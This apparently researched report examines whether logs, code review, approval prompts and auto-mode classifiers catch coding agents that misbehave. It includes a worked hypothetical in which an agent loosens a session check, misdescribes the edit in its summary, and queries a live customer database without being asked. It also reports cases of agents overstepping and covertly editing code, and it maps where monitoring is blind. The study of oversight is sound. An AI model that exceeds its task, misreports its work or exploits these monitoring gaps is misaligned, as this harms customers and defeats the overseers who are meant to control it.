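# Can company logs and code review catch subtle misbehaviour by coding agents?

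## What companies record about coding agents, and what it takes to catch one misbehaving

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and calls tools to finish a software task. Companies use agents for work that programmers used to do by hand, such as fixing bugs, adding features and changing server settings. The agents work on real code, often with access to live systems, and the machines involved produce telemetry, which is an automatic record of what software does. Companies kept most of these records long before agents arrived, to trace failures, satisfy auditors and spot intruders. It is a newer and less settled question whether the same records would expose an agent that writes a security hole into a program or does something nobody asked for.

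Companies most often secure AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, according to a survey of more than 300 security professionals described in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026). Products made specifically for AI security came last. Official guidance is also limited. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026).

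### From task to release

A coding agent starts with a written task, such as a bug report, a ticket or a sentence typed by a developer. A program around the model, called a scaffold, sends it the task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model can only write text. As the programmer Ronacher explained in July 2026, a tool call (one action that an agent requests) is text that the model writes in an agreed format. The scaffold parses that text, runs the command or edits the file, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung observed this loop in Anthropic's coding agent, which repeated tool calls until the request was complete and then wrote a summary for the user.

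A short summary may cover a lot of work. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection from the University of Washington, contains 665,453 steps (calls to the model) from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents use the tool for running commands more than any other. It is also the most open-ended tool, since a command can do almost anything that the account running it can do.

An agent first edits a working copy of the code. To get the edits into the product, the agent or its user opens a pull request, which submits them for review before they join the main code. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its review process in its February 2026 Risk Report. People review code before it enters the shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. Automatic tests then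 confirm that certain security rules still hold, such as a ban on network traffic between two machines. Anthropic applies these steps less consistently to research code than to infrastructure code.

After approval, someone merges the change and a build system releases it. This can happen fast. Willison, who writes a weblog on AI tools, quotes an account of a company where bug reports go straight to an agent and the user usually gets a finished change within an hour. Much of what an agent does never enters a pull request, such as running a command that deletes a database, because it doesn't change any code.

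### Four kinds of record

**The agent's own log** holds the transcript, which is the full record of one run, including instructions, tool calls, results and, where the company keeps it, stated reasoning. It is usually the only record that contains both the instructions and the agent's actions, but it may not be kept for long. Willison (2025) noted that Claude Code stored full session logs on the user's machine and deleted them after 30 days by default.

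**Platform and cloud audit logs** record which account took each action and when. For example, a code-hosting service logs pushes and merges, and a cloud provider logs when servers are created or deleted. An agent that uses a developer's credentials appears under the developer's name.

**Endpoint detection** is security software that watches a computer's processes, files and connections for signs of attack. Anthropic says its own server and endpoint monitoring is aimed at outside attackers and malicious human insiders, and that it "may" also limit a misbehaving model.

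**The review history** consists of the pull request, its description, the changed lines, the test results, and reviewers' comments and approvals. Reading it is already part of someone's job, which isn't true of the other three records at most companies.

These records are evidence of different things. Holmwood (2026), writing for a security firm, compared three places to observe a coding agent's tool calls and concluded that only one shows what actually happened, while the other two describe what should happen. A tool call in a transcript is a request, so an investigator needs a record from the machine to learn which process ran and what else that process started. But the machine's record doesn't show the task that led to the process. Vendors have begun to combine the two kinds of record. *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams* (Veloso, 2026) describes a security product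 that since October 2026 has displayed an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls next to endpoint, identity, cloud and network records.

### Two kinds of misbehaviour

A subtle vulnerability is a security flaw in code that works normally and passes its tests. Suppose an agent writes a page that shows customers their invoices. The code checks that the visitor has logged in and fetches the invoice with the requested number, but it never checks that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Customers who use the page as intended see only their own invoices. The logs record an ordinary file edit, and the endpoint software raises no alert. Someone reading the code can find the flaw only by working out which requests the program should refuse.

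Exceeding the task means taking an action that the user neither asked for nor would have approved, whatever the motive. Anthropic's February report gives two examples that occurred "very rarely": trying to force a change onto the main branch of a repository, and using login credentials in ways the user had not intended. In another example, from Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Claude Code switched off commit signing, a cryptographic proof of who made a change, on a user's laptop. Developers do such things themselves for good reasons, so a reviewer needs a record of the user's instruction as well as the action to tell whether the agent misbehaved.

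Neither definition includes intent, because the harm doesn't depend on it and because motive is the hardest thing to establish. The invoice page leaks other people's data whether the agent overlooked the check or left it out on purpose, and a deleted database is gone either way. An honest mistake and a planted flaw can consist of identical code. The agent's stated reasoning may help if the company has kept it, but Anthropic acknowledges in its pilot report that such reasoning was not consistently faithful to what drove the model's behaviour.

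Honest mistakes are also common enough that deliberate misbehaviour could pass for one. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview lists "writing vulnerable code" among the common mistakes its staff know to expect. A reviewer who finds the missing invoice check will probably fix it and move on, which is reasonable. Someone would have to collect the cases to see a pattern.

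There is little evidence so far on how often coding agents act from bad motives. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code. Anthropic found that when Mythos Preview overstepped in real internal use, it usually did so openly and in pursuit of the assigned task. The company's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, though this figure leaves out whatever the monitoring missed. Intent matters once someone has caught an agent misbehaving, because a deliberately planted flaw is a reason to review everything else the agent wrote.

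### Four conditions for catching an act

For a company to catch an act, four things have to happen. Some record must contain the act. A person or a program must read that part of the record. The reader must recognise that something is wrong. And someone must then act in time to prevent or undo the harm. The chance of a catch is the product

P(catch) = P(recorded) × P(read, if recorded) × P(recognised, if read) × P(acted on in time, if recognised).

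Each factor is a conditional probability, calculated only from the acts that got through the previous step, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. However, all four numbers must describe the same sort of act. For example, a recognition rate measured on blatant cases can't be used in an estimate for subtle ones.

With made-up but unremarkable values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four steps, the product is 0.144, so roughly six in seven acts go uncaught although no single step looks disastrous. Perfect logging would raise the product only to 0.16. Either reading every record or doubling the recognition rate would double it to about 0.29.

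How quickly a company needs to catch misbehaviour depends on the act. A vulnerability does no harm until the code is in use and somebody exploits it, so the company may have weeks to find it, or only an hour if it releases code hourly. To prevent an irreversible deletion, the company has to catch it before the command runs. The quantity to measure is the detection delay, the time between an act and when someone responsible learns of it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines the method AI developers mostly use to check their own agents, in which monitors review actions after the agent has carried them out. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Anthropic relies on such checks mainly where it can reverse the consequences, or where they are small compared with the value of catching the model at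 all.

Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. If each act has a 0.144 chance of discovery and the chances are independent, five acts give a 54% chance of at least one catch. Anthropic relies on a similar argument. It calculates that even if a model misbehaved at the rate most likely to produce exactly one bad act, it would probably commit either none or at least two. But misses are often not independent, because reviewers who do not know about a type of flaw will keep missing it.

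GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asks companies to publish numbers that roughly correspond to these four conditions: the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. It found that outsiders could not assess the monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what they had published, and it knew of no other company that had published anything about its monitoring.

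### How often a check is wrong

A check's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through. Researchers often report recall instead, which is the share of bad actions it catches, so a recall of 91% means a miss rate of 9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are bad, and it depends heavily on how rare bad actions are.

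The monitor in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report had a recall of 50% on synthetic examples of subtle attacks, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At those rates, if ten of 100,000 actions were bad, the monitor would flag five of them along with about 100 harmless actions, so its precision would be just under 5%. If only one action were bad, precision would fall to about 0.5%. Even with such a low false-positive rate, nearly all the flags would be false alarms, and people get tired of reviewing those.

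Companies therefore filter the flags, but each filter can discard a real case of misbehaviour. By February 2026 Anthropic's monitor was a stronger model and ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It had a recall of 91% on 187 synthetic runs and raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the false-alarm filter, so the 91% measures only the monitor's initial flagging, not the chance that a person learns of an act.

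In April, Anthropic reported a test in which the later stage passed on four of five planted transcripts, a very small sample. A real case in the same report is more instructive. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stage did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because that stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour.

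### What control research assumes

AI control research studies how to keep AI systems safe through oversight even if they are not trustworthy. It usually makes favourable assumptions about the overseer. It assumes that the overseer has a complete transcript of what the agent did, knows what the task was, and can stop the agent. It also assumes that a monitor reads everything, or a sample the overseer has chosen, and that the human reviewer's verdict is right. Its assumptions about the agent are unfavourable, since the agent may try to avoid notice.

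Anthropic reports that its monitors see prompts, tool calls and the model's reasoning, which is close to a complete transcript, though they don't cover all agent use. The transcript shows the agent's task only as far as the prompt describes it. In an ordinary company, part of the task may be described in a ticket or a conversation between colleagues, in which case a monitor that reads only the transcript will judge the agent's actions against incomplete instructions.

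Anthropic says in both 2026 reports that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, and that they may miss subtle cases without clear evidence. This greatly limits how far the reviewer's verdict can be trusted on subtle vulnerabilities, which tend to lack such evidence.

The company runs its most autonomous agents either in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, or behind a classifier that can block an action before it happens. It had not tested either safeguard against the dangerous behaviours its report considers. Otherwise, it relies on reversing the damage afterwards.

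The assumption about the agent is changing fastest. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that its Claude Opus 4 model was unable to reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, even when told to. For Mythos Preview, the argument relies more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to hide them and its lack of information about where the monitoring is weak.

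## One agent task traced through a company's logs

Suppose a company runs an online shop, and customers complain that the site logs them out while they are still filling in a long order form. The server sets each session to expire 30 minutes after login and never extends it. A developer starts a coding agent on a work laptop and tells it to fix the session-timeout bug in the ticket. The agent finds the cause and correctly fixes the bug by adding a line that extends the session whenever the customer does something.

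The agent also does two things that nobody asked for. It edits the check that decides whether a session is still valid. The old code compared the expiry time with the current time, and the new code compares only the dates:

```
old:  session.expires_at > now
new:  session.expires_at.date() >= now.date()
```

After the agent's edit, a session that expired at 2 p.m. keeps working until midnight, so anyone who uses a shared computer that evening can order in the previous customer's name. The shop's only test for expired sessions uses one that expired the day before, so it still passes. In its summary, the agent describes the edit as an allowance for small clock differences between servers.

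Then, to try the fix on real data, the agent opens `.env.production`, a file the developer left in the project folder. It uses the live database's password from that file to run a command that lists 200 customers' sessions. The command changes no data, but the developer never asked for it and would have told the agent to use the test database.

The loosened check is a subtle vulnerability, and the live query goes beyond the task. Whether the company could find out about either depends on which records it keeps and how it has set them up.

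### Events that the agent exports

The fullest record is on the laptop. If the agent is Claude Code, it saves a transcript of the session there, including the edit, the database command and the rows the command returned. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, but the deletion runs only while someone is using the program. Transcripts therefore last longer on an unused laptop, and it is safer for an investigator not to start Claude Code there.

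A security team can't search hundreds of laptops this way, so it needs the agents to send events to a central system. Claude Code and Codex can both do this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for passing logs and measurements between programs, but the export is off in both until the company sets it up.

Once logging is on, Anthropic's agent sends an event for each prompt, tool result and permission decision. By default, the event for the live query would contain the tool's name (Bash, which runs commands), whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the size of its input and output in bytes, but not the command or the result. The event for the developer's request would give its length but not its text. An investigator would learn that someone entered a prompt and the agent then ran a command, as happens in nearly every session.

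Administrators can log more through separate settings. One adds the text of prompts, and another adds tool details, including the complete command, so a search for the production server's name would find the live query. Keeping the command's output takes more work. The company can turn on both a setting for tool content and tracing, a beta feature that links each request to everything the agent did in response. Alternatively, it can log the whole exchange between the agent and the model, though Claude Code always removes the model's thinking.

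The same export is less useful for the loosened check. By default, it would show one successful edit. With tool details on, it would also include the file's path and the tool's other arguments, with any value over 512 characters cut short. A one-line change might fit within that limit, but Anthropic states that events leave out code snippets. A company that wants the changed line from this export should therefore rely on the traces.

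Such sparse defaults make sense because prompts and commands often contain things that a company doesn't want to copy into another system. If the agent typed the database password as part of its command, exporting that command would put a live password into the log archive. Anthropic advises companies to enable tool details only if the collecting system is approved to hold that kind of content.

When a developer starts a session, Claude Code has no separate service account, so Anthropic attributes its commands and edits to the developer's Claude account, and the events carry the developer's name. If the company uses an API key, or runs Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the events identify only the installation and the session unless the company adds names itself. In either case, the events come from the agent program, so an investigator can tell that the agent ran the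 command, not the developer. The events also record whether a person approved the call or a setting allowed it, but not which setting.

Codex's logs differ slightly. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed events for prompts, approval decisions and tool results, with prompt text hidden by default. A tool result includes a snippet of the output, so a few customers' rows might end up in the log without anyone deciding to store them. The metadata listed in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* includes a conversation ID, the model and the approval settings but no user name, so the company would have to match the conversation to a person some other way.

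### Transcripts that the vendor keeps

A company can also get a copy from the vendor. Anthropic's Compliance API lets customers download records of how their staff use Claude. Its Activity Feed lists events such as logins, file uploads and settings changes, but not prompts or responses. For customers on the Enterprise plan, the API also provides session transcripts with the prompts, Claude's answers, and its tool calls and their results.

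The transcript would include both of the agent's acts. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the interface cuts each tool input and result to 10,000 bytes by default and returns up to about 1 MiB on request. The edit would fit well within the default limit. If each of the 200 rows took up 100 bytes, an investigator would at first see half of them, enough to recognise customer data.

Anthropic collects these transcripts as requests reach its servers, so they contain only what Claude asked for and what the laptop sent back. If the agent ran an existing project script that queries the live database and prints only "ok", the transcript would contain the script's name and "ok", but not the query. The transcripts also leave out the model's thinking. A reader could see that the agent compared dates, but not whether it had considered a session that expires at two o'clock.

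These copies can outlast the ones on the laptop by years. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives a default retention period of six years for sessions on users' machines, but a customer's own retention period overrides it. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law get 30 days, and sessions under a zero-retention agreement are not included.

Two developers at the same company, doing the same work with the same agent, could leave very different records depending on how they signed in and where the session ran. The transcripts leave out Claude Code sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console (Anthropic's platform for developers), go through another company's cloud, or run on cloud machines rather than the user's own. In its comparison of the two plans, Anthropic lists no audit-log support for Claude Code on the Console and points to OpenTelemetry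 instead.

OpenAI keeps its equivalent logs for Codex for much less time, up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Governance* describes exports that include the text of prompts and responses, the user, the time and the model, but leave out Codex use through an API key. OpenAI tells companies that need the logs for longer to download them continuously. If a customer reported the session flaw six weeks after the change, a company that had not downloaded the logs would find no record of the change in OpenAI's exports.

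### Hooks that report each action

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is another source. It has hooks, which are points in the agent's work where Cursor runs a program the company chooses and passes it a description of what is happening. For example, there is a hook before each shell command and another after each file edit. Claude Code and Codex have hooks too.

Elastic sells software for storing and searching logs. Its *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used hooks on its engineers' machines after realising it had no record of what their agents did. A script of about 280 lines writes one log entry per event, and software already on each machine forwards the entries to a central store. In the first two months after the rollout in May 2026, more than 1,100 machines produced over 13 million events.

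A log like Elastic's includes file paths and full command lines, so it would have one entry for reading `.env.production` and another for the live database query, each naming the developer and the agent. But Elastic chose to leave out file contents, prompts and model responses, partly to assure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. The log would therefore contain the path of the file with the loosened check but not the changed line. It would also lack the agent's instructions, so a reader would have to ask the developer whether the query was part of the job.

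Finding the right log entries is harder than storing them. Elastic warns that agents read `.env` files constantly because the files contain connection settings. In its example, a machine normally shows about four reads of credential files a day, so twenty reads in an hour, outside the project folder, would deserve a look. The agent in the shop's case read only one such file, once, inside the project. The database command is more distinctive, but someone has to think to search for it.

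The agent might also have reached the database without a shell command, through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Elastic's log records these servers by name. Before the rollout, the company knew only about the servers people remembered to mention. The log contained more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users.

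Elastic's rollout also shows how a company can believe it is collecting logs when it isn't. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so no events arrived until people restarted the editor, even though the deployment tool reported success on every machine. Cursor also silently failed to run the script when the script's path contained a space. And Elastic built the script so that a fault could lose a log entry but never hold up the agent. This is sensible for a tool that hundreds of people depend on, but it makes gaps in the log likely.

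### Git, the code host and the build

Git, the version-control system most software teams use, is certain to contain the loosened check once the change reaches the shared code. Each commit stores the state of the files, so anyone can compare the old line with the new one for as long as the repository exists. Git has no record of the live query, because the query changed no files.

Git is poor evidence of who wrote a line of code. It copies the author's name and email address from the settings on the machine, so a commit that the agent makes on the laptop normally carries the developer's name. Claude Code by default names Claude as a co-author in the commit message. Users can turn this off, and even when it is on, it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote and which the developer typed. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent instead commits under its own name and lists the developer as co-author.

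The agent's exported events can fill this gap. With tool details on, recent versions of Claude Code record the identifier of each commit the agent makes. If someone discovers the loosened check a year later, an investigator can use Git to find the commit that introduced it, then use the event to find the session, provided the company still has both the event and a transcript. For subtle flaws, the agent's logs are probably most useful after someone has found the flaw, when they can help an investigator find out what else the agent did that day.

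The code host keeps its own audit log, mostly of administrative actions. GitHub's log would list the push and the merge, with the time and the account responsible, but not the changed lines. GitHub keeps most audit events for 180 days, but Git events, such as pushes and clones, for seven. The log would be more useful if the agent had, say, switched off a rule that protects the main branch, because that change to the host's settings would appear as a separate event.

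Build logs contain the commands that the build server ran and their output. For this change, they would list passing tests, including the one for expired sessions. That entry is accurate and would reassure a reader. The agent ran the live query on the laptop, so the query would appear in the build logs only if the agent had also written it into a test or build script. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, keeps logs for 90 days by default.

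### Cloud and database logs

A cloud provider's audit log covers only requests to the provider's own control systems, such as a request to fetch a password from its secret store. In the example, the agent took the password from a file on the laptop, so there was no request to record. If the company had kept the password in Amazon's secret store, Amazon's CloudTrail log would have recorded the fetch and kept the record for 90 days by default. The entry would show the identity that made the request, most likely the developer's. The log would not contain the query itself in either case, because the query goes straight to the database.

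Whether the database has a record depends on its settings. By default, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, doesn't log new connections, and it logs the text of a query only if the query fails. Turning on statement logging records the text of every query, but not the 200 rows the agent got back. A common reason to leave it off is the amount of text it produces on a busy shop's database.

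The database log would show the shop website's account, because the agent used the website's password. The network address is more useful, because the website's servers connect from a few known addresses and this connection came from somewhere else. A simple rule that flags connections to the live database from unfamiliar addresses could catch the query within minutes. The company wouldn't know from the database alone that an agent was involved, and would probably start by questioning the developer.

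### The two acts, record by record

The table assumes that the agent worked on the developer's laptop and that the password was in a local file.

| Record | On by default? | The loosened check | The live query | Kept for | Name on the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's transcript on the laptop | Yes | The edit in full | Command and output | 30 days by default | The developer's machine |
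| Claude Code's exported events | No | An edit; file path with tool details on | A command; its text with tool details on | As long as the company chooses | Developer, or only an installation ID |
| Codex's exported events | No | A tool result with a snippet of output | A tool result with a snippet of output | As long as the company chooses | A conversation ID |
| Claude's compliance transcripts | No; Enterprise plan only | The edit, up to a size limit | Command and output, up to a size limit | Six years by default | Developer |
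| Codex's compliance export | Only for use through a ChatGPT sign-in | Whatever the prompts and responses contain | Whatever the prompts and responses contain | Up to 30 days | Developer |
| Cursor hooks, as Elastic uses them | No | File path | Credential file's path and full command | 30 days on the machine; longer in the central store | Developer and agent |
| Git history | Yes | Old and new line | Nothing | Life of the repository | Developer, sometimes with the agent as co-author |
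| GitHub's audit log | Yes | The push and the merge | Nothing | 180 days, or seven for Git events | Account that pushed or merged |
| Build log | Yes | Passing tests | Nothing | 90 days on GitHub Actions | Account that started the build |
| Cloud audit log | Yes, for control requests | Nothing | Nothing, unless the password came from the secret store | 90 days on Amazon's cloud | Identity that fetched the password |
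| Database log | Usually not | Nothing | Query text and network address, with logging on | As long as the company chooses | The website's account |

If every product is left at its default settings, the only record of the live query is a file on one laptop, which is deleted after a month. The query passed through the agent, the laptop and the database, and suitable logging at any one of them would leave a usable trace. A company that turns on two or three kinds of logging will probably capture the query in at least one.

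More logging would do almost nothing to help catch the loosened check, because the full edit was on record from the moment the agent committed it. Extra logs would only add copies of that edit, which looks like an ordinary change to session code made during a task about session code. Of the four conditions for catching an act, the live query can fail the first, because it may not appear in any central record. The loosened check meets the first condition, and catching it depends on the third, which is whether a reader recognises what comparing dates will do.

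### Documented events that never arrived

A log may contain less than the vendor's documentation describes. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that this happened twice with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that companies use to build agents for their staff or customers. According to Microsoft's documentation, audit logging was on for all customers, but the log was missing some of the changes that people made to these agents. Copilot Studio isn't a coding agent, but companies rely on this kind of audit log for coding agents too.

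Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found the fault in August 2025 while researching something else. Its researchers created a test agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, and then searched the audit log. Two kinds of event had arrived after 30 minutes, and no others had arrived after a full day. Four documented kinds were missing: changes to how users sign in to the agent, changes to the logging of its conversations, sharing, and publishing. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an internal agent to anonymous visitors, turned off the logging of their conversations and published the agent without creating the audit entries that should have recorded these changes.

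Microsoft rated the problem "important" and had fixed all four events by 5 October, which Datadog confirmed. When Datadog repeated the tests in November, the sign-in and conversation logging events had become unreliable again, appearing only some of the time. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the behaviour. Datadog was still seeing the problem when it published on 10 March.

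Datadog's researchers could spot the gap because they knew which actions they had just taken. Someone who only reads the log can't tell a missing entry from an action that never happened. The shop could easily use the same method by running a harmless query against its live database from a laptop and checking a day later which records contain it. It would need to repeat the test, because logging of the two events failed again within six weeks of the fix.

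### Who collects these logs, and who reads them

There is little good evidence on how many companies collect such logs, and less on how many read them. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent. It also cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems. IDC sells market research and advice to technology buyers. Its director of content marketing wrote the piece, which promotes an IDC research service and gives no sample sizes. The figures also cover containment and confidence rather than logging, and a company that logs everything its agents do may still be unable to stop them.

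The survey that Zeltser described is indirect evidence of which logs companies keep. If companies mostly secure AI with general-purpose tools they already had, they are more likely to have cloud and database logs turned on than prompt logging or hooks, which someone must set up specially for agents. Requests for guidance at NIST's workshops suggest that official bodies have not settled what companies should log.

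Anthropic states that Claude Code only emits events, and that the company's own log system has to spot anomalies, connect sessions and raise alerts. It suggests common alerts for jumps in cost, unusual token use and a high number of sessions from one user. Neither of the agent's acts would trigger any of these, though Anthropic also provides a guide to which events a company can use for security rules.

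Elastic's 13 million events in two months come to more than 200,000 a day, too many to read by hand. Its staff run saved searches, such as one for commands that download a program and run it immediately. Because the log records in detail how individual engineers work, Elastic hides its fields from general security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the log. This protects the engineers' privacy but leaves fewer people who might notice something odd. In its account, Elastic does not report how many cases of misbehaviour the searches have found.

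OpenAI (2026) reports that it logs prompts in its own use of Codex, a setting that is off by default for customers. When security software on a machine raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent that sorts alerts reads the matching Codex logs, including the original request, the tool calls and their results, and the approval decisions. The agent then passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

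This arrangement suits the live query, because the reader would see "fix the session-timeout bug" next to a command that lists customers' sessions from the live database, and the mismatch is plain. But the analysis starts only after an alert, so it depends on whether the endpoint security software raises one. OpenAI also gives no figures on how often the analysis is right. An edit to a project file would not normally raise an alert, so nobody would open the session's log because of the loosened check. Only the pull request's reviewer would have a routine reason to look at that line.

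## Approval prompts and automatic checks on agents that exceed their task

Logs record what an agent has already done. Coding agents also have an earlier check, after the model writes a tool call but before the scaffold runs it. Sometimes the program shows the user the action and waits for them to approve or refuse it. Otherwise a classifier, here a second AI model, compares the action with the user's request and allows or blocks it. Either check could have stopped the shop's agent before it listed 200 customers' sessions.

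Claude Code has both approval prompts and automatic checks. In manual mode, it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier that runs the automatic checks as a research preview, for users who wanted to start a large task and walk away. By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

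### Why people approve almost everything

In manual mode, the shop's developer could have objected at two prompts, one for the edit to the session code and one for the database command. Both would have appeared among dozens of prompts for harmless actions like running the tests. People who answer that many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, and someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them. The company points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object to some things. But a user may reject a plan because another approach is better, which is rarely a reason to refuse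 permission to run a test.

Users' settings are clearer evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

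*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside the company, describes the same habits. It examined 290 user reports and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through with no prompt, because some users would rather accept the risk than answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

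*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still keeping to the limit.

Approving prompts by habit also makes the logs misleading. If the shop's developer had approved the live query without reading the prompt, Claude Code's exported events would show that a person approved it, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that the developer had wanted it.

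### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program allows file reads and searches because they can't change anything. It also allows most edits inside the project folder because developers can review those later in version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier unless a narrower rule already covers them.

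The classifier works in two stages:

1. The model gives a one-word verdict, without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs.
2. If the first verdict is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This decision is final.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally. It is meant to clear false alarms, but it can also clear a few actions that the first stage was right to stop.

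In both stages, the classifier checks the action against a list of things to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logging. It then checks for exceptions and for signs that the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For instance, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job might belong to a colleague.

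The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could sway the verdict, and removes tool results because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. With both restored, the classifier missed more overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

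If the agent cancels job `abc123`, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the ID came from a search or the model made it up. It may also not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to rebuild a program. Depending on a file in the project, `make clean` could delete temporary build files or the source code and its history. The classifier can read that file in an earlier tool call if the agent wrote it during the session, but if the file was already there, the classifier sees only the command.

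After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It also lists blocked actions on a screen where the user can approve them, so there is a record of what the agent tried to do.

In the shop example, the loosened check would never reach the classifier, because it is an edit inside the project. The live query would reach it, but Anthropic's published default rules don't clearly settle whether to block it. They block production deployments and database migrations, but they allow the agent to read a `.env` file and send the credentials to the service they belong to, which is close to what the shop's agent did. The query also changed nothing, so the classifier might well allow it.

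The shop could make a block much more likely by listing its live database as a sensitive location in auto mode's settings. The developer could also have told the agent to stay away from live data, since the classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block. However, the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and in a long session Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

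### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and the classifier in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not in their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, but the command did not run even if the tester approved it.

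The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

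Using both checks together would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a company can't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

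Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason they did so badly, and shorter sessions would help only a little.

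The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect. A developer may read a command more carefully when it would delete their own database, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which made them easier to catch than the shop's live query would be. I expect both block rates to be lower for a command that only reads the wrong database.

The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little unless we also know what share of harmless actions auto mode blocks.

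### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic had published that share in March 2026, for an earlier version of the classifier. Auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Nine misses out of 52 would give that 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). The sample came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it isn't random and contains no overreach that everybody overlooked. The miss rate may be higher for subtle cases.

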